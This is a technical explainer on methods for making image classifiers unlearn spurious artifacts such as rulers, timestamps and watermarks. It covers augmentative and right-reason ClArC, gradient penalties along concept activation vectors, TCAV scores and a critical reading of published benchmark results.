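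How the change divides between w and b depends on incidental details, such as the scale on which the network encodes the ruler. Plain gradient descent from w = 1.5 and b = 0 ends at w = 0.3 and b = −0.6, which happens to be a good solution. If the network encodes the same ruler on a smaller scale, with r = 0.2 and w = 15 instead of r = 2 and w = 1.5, the biased model computes the same scores, but gradient descent changes mostly the bias. A ruler still adds 2.88 to the score, down from 3, and the bias is −2.88. The two cancel on images with a ruler, so the model classifies those correctly. But a malignant lesion without a ruler scores 1 − 2.88 = −1.88, and the model misses the cancer.

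That error goes away if the map stays in place at test time, since every test image then has the same value of r as the training images. The model is then insensitive to real rulers, but only because the map overwrites them, as in P-ClArC. With p between 0 and 1, the head trains on images of both classes with and without the artifact, so the bias alone cannot cancel the artifact's effect.

Published descriptions of the method differ in how many samples receive the artifact. In the general theory of Anders and colleagues, every clean training sample receives it (p = 1), but their experiments used rates of 20 and 50 percent. Dreyer and colleagues and *Reveal to Revise* say that A-ClArC adds the artifact to all samples in the fine-tuning phase, which taken literally also means p = 1.

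The descriptions also differ on whether the map stays in the network at test time. The algorithm printed by Anders and colleagues returns the network with the random module still inside, but they report accuracy on validation data without any added artifact, which makes sense only if they switched the module off. Dreyer and colleagues also add the artifact only during fine-tuning. Delzer and Bender, however, explain that A-ClArC moves all data points to the artifact mean so that the model can no longer use the artifact to tell the classes apart, which fits a map that stays in place. Anyone who reimplements A-ClArC has to choose p and decide whether to keep the map at test time, and the combination to avoid is p = 1 with the map removed after fine-tuning.

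### First test: colored digits

The original experiments, from 2020, are mainly of historical interest, since later studies tested A-ClArC against more methods and with better-aligned CAVs. Anders and colleagues took their networks for colored MNIST digits, some of which were only about 10 percent accurate when every test image was colored. They trained these networks for another 10 epochs with 20 percent of the images of every digit colored, instead of only one digit. Afterwards, all the networks did almost as well on colored test images as on ordinary ones, where their accuracy was about 99 percent.

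Two features of this set-up made the task easier than it would be in practice. The researchers colored the images themselves, so they could reproduce the artifact exactly without a CAV. They also colored the same share of images for every digit, which removed the correlation between color and digit. The result confirms the basic idea that a network stops using an artifact once the artifact no longer predicts the class. The experiment did not test whether a vector in activation space can replace the artifact itself.

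### Second test: artifacts pasted into photographs

The next experiments used VGG-16, pretrained on ImageNet, and a subset of 100 ImageNet classes. For each artifact, Anders and colleagues fine-tuned one model with A-ClArC for 10 epochs and a second with the same settings but unmodified images. The second model served as a control, because fine-tuning alone can change how much a network relies on an artifact. They then measured accuracy on the ordinary validation images and on copies with the artifact added to every image.

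In the first round they cut the artifacts out of affected images and pasted them onto others. The results were mixed:

| Artifact | Class | Effect of A-ClArC on images with the artifact |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern of puzzle pieces | jigsaw puzzle | large improvement |
| Chinese characters across the image | carton | clear improvement |
| Mannequin head | stole (a kind of shawl) | slight improvement |
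| Watermark | garbage truck | very slight at best |
| Small Alibaba watermark | carton | none visible |
| Rounded image corners | stole | none visible |

The puzzle pattern reduced accuracy the most. When every image had the pattern, the comparison model's accuracy collapsed, while A-ClArC restored it to about 50 percent. Accuracy on ordinary images did not visibly decline for any artifact.

The cases without improvement are weak evidence against the method, because the comparison model hardly suffered from those artifacts either, which left little to correct. Anders and colleagues suggest reasons for two of these cases. The Alibaba watermark occurs in many ImageNet classes, and it is so small and close to the edge that cropping probably removed it from many training images. The rounded corners are also small and appear in only a few pictures of stoles. The researchers conclude that pasting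 works for artifacts that are very prominent in the image but may have no significant effect on others.

Pasting also requires an artifact that one can cut out. A watermark looks the same in every picture, but a mannequin head appears in different places and poses, so a single cut-out covers only one version of it.

### Third test: artifacts added to activations

In the second round on ImageNet, Anders and colleagues represented each artifact by a CAV. They again fine-tuned for 10 epochs on 100 classes and added the CAV with 50 percent probability. They describe the addition as an equal mixture of the activations and the CAV, although in their theory they propose the map to the artifact mean for this purpose. They ran the experiment at the input (layer 0), layer 4 and layer 10 of VGG-16's feature extractor.

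The four artifacts were the puzzle pattern, a grey border around pictures of mountain bikes, a colored pattern on ocarinas (small wind instruments) and the mannequin head. Accuracy on ordinary images was the same with and without A-ClArC. When the researchers added the CAV to the activations of every validation image, the A-ClArC model was far more accurate than the comparison model for all four artifacts. At the best layer, it was almost as accurate as on ordinary images.

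Augmentative ClArC worked best at the input for the puzzle pattern, which is simple and can be described pixel by pixel, and at layer 10 for the mannequin head. This fits the finding that complex artifacts separate better in deeper layers. However, the comparison between layers is confounded, because the choice of layer also changes how much of the network can train, and the researchers added a different vector at each layer in the test.

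A more serious limitation is that the test added the same CAV that the model had trained with. A model that has seen a vector added to half of its training samples should learn to tolerate that vector, whether or not it is related to mannequin heads. Anders and colleagues acknowledge that the test shows invariance to the artifact only if the CAV represents the artifact correctly.

To check this, they compared heatmaps of the model before and after fine-tuning, using real images that contained the artifact. The difference between the two heatmaps shows which parts of the image the model now relies on less. The check is not circular because the images were not modified with a CAV.

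The example image for the jigsaw class was a panda with three visible puzzle-piece shapes. After A-ClArC, the shapes contributed less and the panda's head contributed more. The comparison model slightly reduced the contribution of one shape and barely changed the others. In the mountain-bike picture, A-ClArC reduced the contribution of the border and increased that of the bike and its rider. With A-ClArC, the affected regions also stayed the same from epoch to epoch and changed only in strength, whereas in the comparison model they moved around. Both models reduced the contribution of the mannequin head, but A-ClArC reduced it more completely and reduced the stole's contribution less.

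The check failed for the ocarina, where neither model learned to ignore the whole colored pattern. Anders and colleagues suspect that the CAV did not capture the artifact, either because the pattern varies too much between images or because the example images did not define it precisely enough. Yet the ocarina model had passed the accuracy test along with the other three, so that test cannot distinguish a successful correction from one that used the wrong vector.

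The heatmaps are thus the better evidence, but the published comparison shows only one example image per class, and readers have to judge by eye whether the right pixels lost influence. A stronger test would add the artifact to the images themselves and measure accuracy, as Anders and colleagues did in the same paper for P-ClArC on the colored digits. The corrected model outperformed the original on colored images, but the results varied considerably between digits, possibly because each CAV came from images of a single digit and described the color less well in the others.

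## Right-Reason ClArC: penalizing the gradient along the artifact direction

A-ClArC changes the activations that the model head trains on but otherwise uses ordinary training. Dreyer and colleagues developed RR-ClArC to address two limits of this approach. A-ClArC cannot correct one class without affecting the others, and it may only partly unlearn the artifact because its loss does not measure how much the model still relies on the artifact. RR-ClArC leaves the activations unchanged and adds a loss term that grows with the model's response to the artifact direction.

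### The ancestor: Right for the Right Reasons

The idea comes from a method that works on the input itself. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, penalize the input gradient, which gives the rate at which the output changes when one input value changes. For an image, it has one entry per pixel and color channel, and large entries mark the pixels to which the prediction is most sensitive. A person supplies a mask A that is 1 wherever the model should ignore the input and 0 elsewhere. For an image with label y, the loss is

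−log p_y + λ₁ Σ_d (A_d · ∂/∂x_d Σ_k log p_k)² + λ₂‖θ‖²,

where p_k is the predicted probability of class k, d runs over the input values and θ contains the network's weights. The first term is the usual classification loss, the second penalizes the gradient inside the mask, and the third is an ordinary penalty on large weights.

Ross and colleagues decided against the alternative of enlarging the gradient in the relevant places, because nobody knows in advance how large it should be there, and it should often be small for images far from the decision boundary.

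The researchers tested the penalty on tiny color images that a network could classify by either of two rules. In one class, the four corner pixels had the same color and the three middle pixels of the top row all had different colors; in the other class, neither was true. The network learned the corner rule every time, but switched to the other rule when the gradient at the corners was penalized. The researchers also placed a grey patch in a random corner of each MNIST digit. The patch's shade indicated the digit in the training set but was random in the test set. Without the penalty, the network reached 99.6 percent accuracy on the training set and 55 percent on the test set. With the gradient penalized at the patches, its test accuracy was about 96 percent, the same as that network's accuracy on ordinary MNIST.

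A mask works for a patch because the patch and the digit occupy different pixels. If the artifact is a change in brightness, the mask has to cover the whole image, so the penalty pushes every entry of the input gradient towards zero, including those for the bones in a hand X-ray. Ross and colleagues note that a mask of all ones encourages small gradients everywhere, which can help a model generalize but does not penalize any particular rule. When Dreyer and colleagues used such masks for brightness and for the hidden text in skin images, the corrected models' heatmaps highlighted arbitrary features.

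A CAV avoids this problem because it represents the change in brightness as one direction in activation space. The last convolutional layer of VGG-16 has 512 feature maps, so the model can still use the 511 directions orthogonal to the penalized one.

### From a small step to a penalty

If the model ignores the artifact, moving an image's activations a small distance ε along the CAV should not change the output:

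f̃(a(x) + εh) − f̃(a(x)) = 0.

Let ∇ₐf̃ be the gradient of the output with respect to the activations, a vector with one entry for each of the m activations. For small ε, the left-hand side is approximately

ε ∇ₐf̃(a(x)) · h.

Dividing by ε and letting ε go to zero turns the requirement into ∇ₐf̃(a(x)) · h = 0. The output may still change in any direction at right angles to h. In practice a network will not satisfy this exactly for every image, so Dreyer and colleagues penalize the square of the left-hand side:

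L_RR(x) = (∇ₐf̃(a(x)) · h)².

The square treats positive and negative values alike. This matters because an artifact can also count against a class, as collars do for blond hair in CelebA. The full loss for an image x with label y is

L(x, y) = L_class(f(x), y) + λ L_RR(x),

where L_class is the usual classification loss and λ is the penalty weight. With λ = 0, fine-tuning produces the vanilla model. The penalty applies to every training image and needs no artifact labels, which serve only to compute the CAV.

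The value of λ means little by itself, because doubling the length of h makes the penalty four times as large. On the hand X-rays, Dreyer and colleagues found that the best value was 10⁸ for VGG-16 and 5 · 10¹¹ for EfficientNet-B0.

### One training step

A training step has four parts:

1. Run a batch of images through the frozen layers to get the activations a(x), then through the model head to get the class scores, and compute the classification loss.
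2. Go backward from the scores through the head and stop at the CAV layer. This gives ∇ₐf̃(a(x)).
3. Take the dot product with h, square it, multiply it by λ and add it to the classification loss.
4. Differentiate the sum with respect to the head's weights and update them.

The fourth part differs from ordinary training because the penalty contains a gradient that depends on the weights. The computer therefore has to differentiate through the result of the second part, which is called double backpropagation. Drucker and Le Cun used it in 1992 to penalize input gradients in general. Double backpropagation makes each step somewhat slower than a step of A-ClArC.

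At a convolutional layer, the gradient has one value for every position in every feature map, while a CAV computed after max-pooling has one number per map. To compute a model's sensitivity to a concept, Pahde and colleagues multiply each gradient value by the CAV's number for that map, then sum the products over all maps and positions. The sum measures how sensitive the model is to adding the artifact direction at all positions at once.

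The layers up to the CAV stay frozen for the same reason as in A-ClArC. Dreyer and colleagues suggest that one could unfreeze these layers afterwards and fine-tune the whole network on clean data. The data would have to be clean because RR-ClArC leaves the link between artifact and class in the training set, so further training on the original images without the penalty would reward the shortcut again.

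### The penalty in the two-feature example

Write the model head of the two-feature example as

f̃(a) = us + wr + b,

with lesion weight u = 1, ruler weight w = 1.5 and bias b = 0. Its gradient with respect to the activations is (u, w) = (1, 1.5) for every image. With h = (0, 1), the dot product is 1.5 and the penalty is 1.5² = 2.25.

As a function of the weights, the penalty is w². Its derivative is 2w for the ruler weight and zero for the lesion weight and the bias. If α is the learning rate, the penalty's share of a gradient step is

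w ← w − 2αλw = (1 − 2αλ)w,

and u and b stay the same. With αλ = 0.1, each step reduces the ruler weight by a fifth, from 1.5 to 1.2, 0.96, 0.77, 0.61 and 0.49. After five steps it is below 0.5, and the model classifies a benign lesion with a ruler correctly.

The classification loss counteracts the penalty because the training data still contains malignant images with a ruler, and each one pushes the ruler weight up. The weight settles where the two effects balance. The table shows this point under the assumptions used earlier for A-ClArC, with a ruler in half of the malignant images.

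| Penalty weight λ | Final ruler weight w |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.007 |

For large λ, the remaining weight is roughly proportional to 1/λ. A-ClArC has no comparable control, since even a poison rate of 0.9 left a ruler weight of 0.26. The lesion feature is unpenalized here only because h is exactly at right angles to it.

### Small steps and large steps

The derivation assumes a small step along h, but a real ruler moves the activations by a large one. The difference does not matter in a linear head, because the gradient is the same everywhere. But a nonlinear head can have zero gradient at every training image and still respond to the ruler.

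Suppose the head computes

s + 3 · [max(0, r − 0.5) − max(0, r − 1.5)].

The term in brackets is 0 for r below 0.5, rises to 1 between 0.5 and 1.5, and stays at 1 above that. All training images have r = 0 or r = 2, where the function is flat, so the penalty is zero. Yet a ruler still adds 3 to the score, as in the biased model, and a benign lesion with a ruler is still classified as malignant, with a score of +2. Two hidden ReLU units can compute this function.

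In *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) observed the same problem when they trained a small network on points in a plane. They penalized the gradient along the vertical coordinate so that the network would ignore it. The decision boundary was nearly vertical at every training point, as intended, but it curved over its whole length, so the prediction still depended on the vertical coordinate. Adding a strong penalty on the size of the weights straightened the boundary.

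They also analyzed the problem for Gaussian process regression, a method that assigns probabilities to functions according to how smooth they are. Their lower bound on the change in output grows with the size of the step, even if the gradient along the irrelevant feature is zero at all training points. The bound becomes small only if the method assigns much higher probability to functions that vary slowly. Such smoothing affects the useful features too and can reduce accuracy.

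Heo and colleagues recommend training on perturbed images instead. They change the pixels inside the mask, either at random or in the way that most increases the loss, and train the model to still give the right label. This works less well when there are many irrelevant features, because it is easy to miss the harmful changes among so many possible ones. Combining perturbations with a gradient penalty gave the best results in their experiments.

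A-ClArC resembles the perturbation approach, since it moves activations to the artifact mean and trains the head on the result. It perturbs only one direction, so it should avoid the difficulty with many irrelevant features. Combining A-ClArC and RR-ClArC therefore looks promising, though Heo and colleagues worked with pixel masks and their results may not carry over to CAVs.

How much the problem matters for RR-ClArC depends on the model head. VGG-16 has three fully connected layers after its last convolutional layer, so its head can represent functions like the one above. ResNet-18 has only one, so its head is closer to linear. Real artifacts also vary more than the ruler in the example. If r takes many values between 0 and 2, some images lie on the slope and incur a penalty. The most direct check is accuracy on images that contain the artifact, because it tests the full step.

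### Correcting one class or all of them

A classifier with k classes has k scores, and each can respond to the artifact differently. Write

Sᵢ(x) = ∇ₐf̃ᵢ(a(x)) · h

for the sensitivity of class i, meaning the rate at which its score changes along the CAV. Dreyer and colleagues introduce a class vector m with one entry per class and penalize the weighted sum

L_RR(x) = (∇ₐ[m · f̃(a(x))] · h)² = (Σᵢ mᵢSᵢ(x))².

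They consider three choices of m: all ones, a random sign for each class, or a 1 for a single class and zeros for the others.

With all ones, the sensitivities can cancel. We can split the score of the two-feature example into two class scores, (s + 1.5r)/2 for "malignant" and −(s + 1.5r)/2 for "benign". Their difference is the original score, so the verdicts are the same. A ruler raises the first score and lowers the second, with sensitivities of 0.75 and −0.75, which sum to zero.

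| Class vector m | Weighted sum | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) or (−1, −1) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, −1) or (−1, 1) | 1.5 or −1.5 | 2.25 |
| (1, 0), "malignant" only | 0.75 | 0.56 |

The all-ones penalty is zero although the model relies on the ruler as much as before. Dreyer and colleagues therefore draw each entry of m at random from −1 and +1, anew for every image. In the example, half of the draws produce a penalty of 2.25 and the other half produce none, so the average is 1.125. This equals 0.75² + 0.75², which is no coincidence. For independent random signs, the products of different classes average out, leaving

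E[(Σᵢ mᵢSᵢ)²] = Σᵢ Sᵢ².

On average, random signs penalize the sensitivity of every class separately, and they need only one backward pass per image. Computing the sum of squares directly would take one pass per class, or 1,000 passes per image for ImageNet.

The formula also shows a more basic weakness of the all-ones vector. Class probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, but the sum of the sensitivities measures how far the artifact shifts all the scores together. If the head is a single linear layer, the all-ones penalty changes the weights of every class by the same vector, so the differences between scores and the predictions stay the same. In a head with hidden layers, the penalty can still help by making the hidden units respond less to the artifact.

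The single-class option addresses the other limit of A-ClArC. A timestamp should not count as evidence for a tench (a fish), but the features that respond to it may help the model recognize a digital clock. Using a 1 for "tench" and zeros for all other classes means the penalty does not apply to the "digital clock" score. Dreyer and colleagues found on ImageNet that classes that benefit from such features keep their accuracy.

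This option has a drawback when there are few classes. Suppose that, in the two-class example, the penalty removes the ruler's effect on the "malignant" score but not on the "benign" score. The difference between the scores is then s + 0.75r. For a benign lesion with a ruler, this is −1 + 1.5 = +0.5. The model still classifies the lesion as malignant because the ruler still lowers the "benign" score. With 1,000 classes, the score of the corrected class matters more than that of any single competitor, but the same effect can occur if the artifact lowers the scores of the closest competitors.

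### The TCAV score

The sensitivity Sᵢ(x) is older than RR-ClArC. Kim and colleagues proposed it as a measure of how a concept influences a class, in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), the paper that introduced CAVs. Their method is called TCAV, short for "testing with concept activation vectors". The TCAV score is the share of images for which the sensitivity is positive:

TCAV = (number of images with S(x) > 0) / (number of images).

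Kim and colleagues compute the score over all images of a class, while the ClArC studies use images that contain the artifact. According to Schnoor and colleagues, a score near 1 means that the concept mostly raises the class score, a score near 0 means that the concept mostly lowers it, and 0.5 is neutral. A CAV can be meaningless, which makes its score meaningless too, so Kim and colleagues train several CAVs for the same concept and use a t-test to check whether the scores differ from 0.5.

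The TCAV score depends only on the sign of each image's sensitivity. In the two-feature example, the original score's sensitivity to the ruler is w for every image, so the TCAV score is 1 whether w is 1.5 or 0.007. If w were exactly zero, the model would ignore the ruler completely, but the TCAV score would be 0 because no image would have a positive sensitivity. A corrected model can be expected to score 0.5 only if it keeps small sensitivities of random sign.

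Dreyer and colleagues therefore also report the average magnitude:

TCAV_sens = (1/n) Σₓ |S(x)|.

The two measures can give quite different impressions. For ResNet-18 and the hidden text in skin images, RR-ClArC lowered the TCAV score only from 1.00 to 0.76, which suggests that much of the shortcut survived, but the average magnitude fell by almost 99 percent. However, the magnitude depends on the length of h and the scale of the class scores. Halving all of a model's class scores would halve the magnitude without changing any predictions.

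Both measures also need a correct direction. Pahde and colleagues tested this on the computer-generated birds, where the model has to use the body part that defines the class, so |TCAV − 0.5| should be close to its maximum of 0.5. With pattern-CAVs it was exactly 0.5 for VGG-16 and EfficientNet-B0, while filter-CAVs gave lower values. For ResNet-18, every type of CAV scored 0.5. In some pictures where the wing was the defining part, the filter-CAV for VGG-16 gave a negative sensitivity, as if the wing counted against the class.

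Low sensitivity along h is weak evidence that RR-ClArC works, because fine-tuning minimized the square of that sensitivity. If h misses part of the artifact, the measure misses it too. When Pahde and colleagues evaluate a corrected model, they avoid this problem by replacing h with each image's change in activations, a(x̃) − a(x). This measure is still local, so a head with flat regions like the one described above would pass.

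### Ablations

Dreyer and colleagues varied the components of RR-ClArC one by one, using VGG-16.

RR-ClArC differentiates the class scores, whereas Ross and colleagues differentiate the sum of the log-probabilities. In the ablation, the class scores gave more stable results. Log-probabilities strongly increased clean accuracy on the hand X-rays but failed to unlearn the timestamp on ImageNet. Summing them also rules out corrections for single classes, since the sum covers all classes. Weighting the class scores with random signs did slightly better than weighting them all by one. This small gap may not hold for other networks, because VGG-16 has hidden layers in its head through which the all-ones penalty can act.

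The researchers tried three penalties: the square of the dot product between the gradient and the CAV, its absolute value, and the cosine similarity between the two vectors. None was clearly better than the others. The square pushes the dot product toward zero more weakly as it gets smaller, while the absolute value pushes with constant strength. The cosine similarity does not depend on the gradient's length, so a model can lower it by relying less on the artifact or by relying more on everything else.

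With a small λ, the model tended to need more epochs to converge, while a larger λ took effect within about one epoch. With a very large λ, accuracy fell sharply as training continued. The 10 epochs that Dreyer and colleagues used in their main experiments are therefore more than necessary with a large λ, and can reduce accuracy if λ is too high.

As the penalty weight λ increased, accuracy on images with the artifact rose and then fell. In the heatmaps, the artifact contributed least near the peak in accuracy. At larger values of λ, the heatmaps for the hand X-rays and the skin images no longer made sense.

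The two-feature example has no such turning point, at least in the final weights, since a larger λ only brings the ruler weight closer to zero. Dreyer and colleagues expect a strong penalty to do harm when the CAV is not perfectly aligned or when the artifact is entangled with useful features, because the penalty then also applies to features the model needs. At moderate λ the classification loss can preserve these features, but at very large λ the penalty outweighs it.

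A large λ can also make training unstable. In the example, each update multiplies the ruler weight by 1 − 2αλ. At αλ = 0.5 the weight drops to zero in one step, at αλ = 1 it flips between 1.5 and −1.5, and above that its magnitude grows with every step. This instability could contribute to the decline at very large λ, though the ablation does not separate it from the effect of a poor direction.

Finding the turning point requires images in which the artifact does not predict the class. Ross and colleagues warn that accuracy on a validation set with the same misleading cues as the training set is a poor guide to λ. They recommend raising λ until the penalty and the classification loss are about equally large at the start of training. In their test, accuracy was highest in this range, and being off by a factor of ten made little difference. When the penalty was so large that the classification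 loss became negligible, the model did no better than random guessing. Dreyer and colleagues instead tried a wide range of values and picked the best on a validation set.

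## What each method gains and what it costs in clean accuracy

Dreyer and colleagues made the most direct comparison of A-ClArC and RR-ClArC in the 2024 paper that introduced RR-ClArC. They corrected three networks (VGG-16, ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0) on four data sets with both methods, and also with P-ClArC and the pixel-mask penalty of Ross and colleagues. The networks date from 2014 to 2019, so the results may not carry over to newer designs such as vision transformers.

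### The twelve settings

Three of the data sets contain the inserted artifacts from the alignment tests:

- Bone Age contains 12,611 hand X-rays in five age groups. The researchers brightened 20 percent of the X-rays in one group by moving every pixel 30 percent of the way to white.
- ISIC 2019 contains 25,331 skin images in eight classes. The hidden text message takes up the lowest two or three bits of the pixel values in 8 to 12.5 percent of the melanoma images.
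- ImageNet has 1,000 classes. The researchers printed the timestamp on half of the pictures of tench. To strengthen the shortcut, they also printed it on 0.1 percent of the pictures of all classes and relabeled those as tench. If the classes are about equally large, this adds twice as many relabeled pictures as there are real tench with a timestamp.

In CelebA, where the task is to identify people with blond hair, the collar was already in the data and appears in 6 percent of the blond portraits.

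Every model, including the vanilla model, was fine-tuned for 10 epochs. All the ClArC methods used signal-CAVs. For the three inserted artifacts, the biased test set contains test images that all have the artifact added. For CelebA, it contains real portraits with a collar, so clean and biased accuracy may differ for reasons other than the collar.

| Data set | Network | Clean: vanilla | Clean: A-ClArC | Clean: RR-ClArC | Biased: vanilla | Biased: A-ClArC | Biased: RR-ClArC |
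|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bone Age | VGG-16 | 78.8 | 77.8 | 78.8 | 49.8 | 69.0 | 77.7 |
| Bone Age | ResNet-18 | 75.1 | 74.8 | 71.1 | 46.3 | 57.4 | 74.2 |
| Bone Age | EfficientNet-B0 | 78.2 | 78.0 | 77.6 | 44.3 | 54.2 | 70.3 |
| ISIC 2019 | VGG-16 | 76.2 | 75.2 | 74.3 | 34.9 | 49.5 | 57.0 |
| ISIC 2019 | ResNet-18 | 81.8 | 77.1 | 78.5 | 56.8 | 65.0 | 71.2 |
| ISIC 2019 | EfficientNet-B0 | 84.2 | 77.7 | 78.7 | 62.9 | 72.8 | 75.6 |
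| ImageNet | VGG-16 | 68.7 | 67.7 | 68.5 | 43.5 | 60.9 | 62.6 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 66.7 | 65.0 | 66.5 | 52.9 | 63.3 | 64.0 |
| ImageNet | EfficientNet-B0 | 73.9 | 71.4 | 73.9 | 53.2 | 69.9 | 70.8 |
| CelebA | VGG-16 | 93.7 | 93.0 | 93.6 | 82.8 | 90.4 | 92.6 |
| CelebA | ResNet-18 | 96.8 | 96.1 | 95.8 | 58.3 | 62.9 | 75.3 |
| CelebA | EfficientNet-B0 | 96.6 | 96.7 | 92.0 | 58.3 | 60.6 | 77.6 |
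| Mean change from vanilla | | | −1.7 | −1.8 | | +11.0 | +18.7 |

All values are percentages. The last row and the other averages below are calculated from the published figures and do not appear in the paper.

Both methods reduce clean accuracy by about the same amount, but RR-ClArC improves accuracy more on images with the artifact. In the nine settings with an inserted artifact, the vanilla model was on average 27 points less accurate on biased images than on clean ones. A-ClArC recovered about half of that difference and RR-ClArC about three quarters.

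RR-ClArC had higher biased accuracy than A-ClArC in all twelve settings. Its lead averaged 14 points on the X-rays, 11 on CelebA, 5.5 on the skin images and only 1 on ImageNet, where the standard error of each score is about 0.7. On ImageNet the clearer difference was in clean accuracy, which fell by an average of 1.7 points with A-ClArC and 0.1 with RR-ClArC.

### How large the loss of clean accuracy is

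Dreyer and colleagues write that RR-ClArC does not significantly hurt clean accuracy. The loss was one point or less in seven of the twelve settings. The larger losses in the other five are worth checking against the published standard errors. If the errors of two scores are independent, the standard error of their difference is the square root of the sum of the squared standard errors. By convention, a loss of more than about twice that value counts as significant.

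| Setting | Vanilla | RR-ClArC | Loss | Standard error of the loss | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC 2019, EfficientNet-B0 | 84.2 ± 0.7 | 78.7 ± 0.8 | 5.5 | 1.1 | 5.2 |
| CelebA, EfficientNet-B0 | 96.6 ± 2.0 | 92.0 ± 2.8 | 4.6 | 3.4 | 1.3 |
| Bone Age, ResNet-18 | 75.1 ± 1.2 | 71.1 ± 1.3 | 4.0 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| ISIC 2019, ResNet-18 | 81.8 ± 0.8 | 78.5 ± 0.8 | 3.3 | 1.1 | 2.9 |
| ISIC 2019, VGG-16 | 76.2 ± 0.8 | 74.3 ± 0.9 | 1.9 | 1.2 | 1.6 |

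Three of the five losses in clean accuracy pass the threshold. With twelve comparisons, chance could produce a ratio of 2.3 but is very unlikely to produce one of 5.2. The claim is therefore too strong for the skin images, where EfficientNet-B0 made about a third more errors after the correction.

Both models classify the same test images, so their mistakes are probably correlated, and the uncertainty in the difference between them is probably smaller than one would calculate from the standard errors in the table. However, the published standard errors for the X-rays and skin images match what the size of the test set alone would produce, so they appear to leave out variation between training runs, which could be considerable.

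A-ClArC preserves clean accuracy no better than RR-ClArC on the skin images, where it lowered accuracy by 6.5 points for EfficientNet-B0 and 4.7 for ResNet-18. It avoided the two other large losses, on CelebA with EfficientNet-B0 and on the X-rays with ResNet-18. But in those two cases it also gained much less on biased images, with 2 points against RR-ClArC's 19 on CelebA and 11 against 28 on the X-rays.

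Whether a correction pays off depends on how common the artifact is where people use the model. Suppose a share π of the images contains it. If a correction loses c points on clean images and gains g points on biased ones, overall accuracy changes by

πg − (1 − π)c,

which is positive when π is above c/(c + g). With the average figures, the break-even share is about 9 percent for RR-ClArC and 13 percent for A-ClArC. For EfficientNet-B0 on the skin images, it is 30 percent for RR-ClArC and 40 percent for A-ClArC. These figures assume that the artifact is equally common in all classes. In a clinic where rulers still appear mostly beside malignant lesions, the shortcut would often give the right answer, so the gain would be smaller and the break-even share higher.

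### Tuning and the choice of yardstick

Dreyer and colleagues tuned RR-ClArC's penalty weight λ separately for each of the twelve settings. They report no comparable search for A-ClArC, although its results can depend heavily on the share of samples that receive the artifact. Part of the 8-point difference in average gain may therefore come from tuning, but the paper does not show how much.

RR-ClArC's losses in clean accuracy also depend on the value of λ selected in the search. A smaller value would usually have left more of the original model intact. The researchers do not state how they weighed clean accuracy against biased accuracy when they picked λ, and someone who cares more about clean images could have chosen a different value. In their plots of all the values they tried, RR-ClArC usually offered the best trade-off.

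RR-ClArC's advantage is clearer in the TCAV scores. Their average distance from the neutral value of 0.5 was 0.37 for the vanilla models, 0.21 for A-ClArC and 0.07 for RR-ClArC. But TCAV measures the sensitivity that RR-ClArC minimizes, so this comparison inherently favors RR-ClArC.

TCAV results can also differ widely between methods with similar biased accuracy. On ImageNet with EfficientNet-B0, A-ClArC had a TCAV score of 0.90 (which suggests that most of the shortcut remained) and RR-ClArC had 0.56, but their biased accuracies were 69.9 and 70.8 percent. On CelebA with ResNet-18, RR-ClArC reduced the average magnitude of the sensitivity by 98 percent and the pixel-mask penalty reduced it by only 3 percent, but the corrected models had almost the same biased accuracy (75.3 and 74.7 percent).

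A fairer measure is the share of a model's explanation heatmap that falls on the artifact's pixels, because RR-ClArC does not minimize it directly. It applies only to the timestamp and the collar, because the other two artifacts cover the whole image. Across the six settings with those artifacts, the share averaged 18 percent for the vanilla models, 15 percent for A-ClArC and 11 percent for RR-ClArC. RR-ClArC had a lower share than A-ClArC in all six, which supports the ranking by biased accuracy.

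### Projection and pixel masks

P-ClArC was the least predictable method. In eight settings it changed clean accuracy by about one point or less. In the other four, clean accuracy collapsed:

| Setting | Clean: vanilla | Clean: P-ClArC | Biased: vanilla | Biased: P-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, VGG-16 | 93.7 | 56.6 | 82.8 | 60.8 |
| ISIC 2019, ResNet-18 | 81.8 | 60.8 | 56.8 | 59.9 |
| Bone Age, EfficientNet-B0 | 78.2 | 65.2 | 44.3 | 35.1 |
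| ISIC 2019, EfficientNet-B0 | 84.2 | 19.7 | 62.9 | 29.6 |

Anders and colleagues found that P-ClArC barely changed accuracy on images without the artifact, but the later results show that this does not hold in general. When P-ClArC works, it can match RR-ClArC. With VGG-16, the two performed equally well on the timestamp and almost equally well on the brightened X-rays. Because P-ClArC needs no training, it is worth trying first, provided that someone checks clean accuracy afterwards.

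The pixel-mask penalty lost the least clean accuracy, 0.6 points on average, but raised biased accuracy by only 7 points. The average gain was 14 points on CelebA but only 2 on the brightened X-rays. Dreyer and colleagues conclude that the penalty works only for artifacts with a definite location. The skin images fit this conclusion less neatly. Their hidden message covers the whole image, yet the average gain was 6 points, the same as for the timestamp. The corrected models' arbitrary heatmaps support the conclusion better than their accuracy does.

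### Why clean accuracy falls

Accuracy fell on the clean test images for the X-rays, skin images and ImageNet photos. These images do not contain the artifact, so the drop cannot come from losing it as a shortcut. Dreyer and colleagues attribute the losses to entanglement between the artifact and useful features. They add that clean accuracy could also rise if the model finds other features to rely on.

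*Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from melanoma detection. The color patterns that indicate certain lesions may share directions with natural variation in skin tone, so correcting for skin tone could weaken the model's response to those lesions.

The two-feature example shows why entanglement can ruin P-ClArC but leave a fine-tuned model unharmed. Suppose a ruler now raises the lesion feature s by 1 as well as the ruler feature r by 2, so that its direction is (1, 2). P-ClArC moves every image along this direction until its projection onto the direction matches that of the average clean malignant image, (1, 0). This moves a benign lesion without a ruler from (−1, 0) to (−0.6, 0.8). The unchanged model head s + 1.5r then gives it a score of +0.6 and misclassifies it as malignant. Fine-tuning can instead learn the head s − 0.5r. A ruler changes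 this score by 1 − 0.5 · 2 = 0, so the RR-ClArC penalty is zero, and the head still classifies all four kinds of image correctly.

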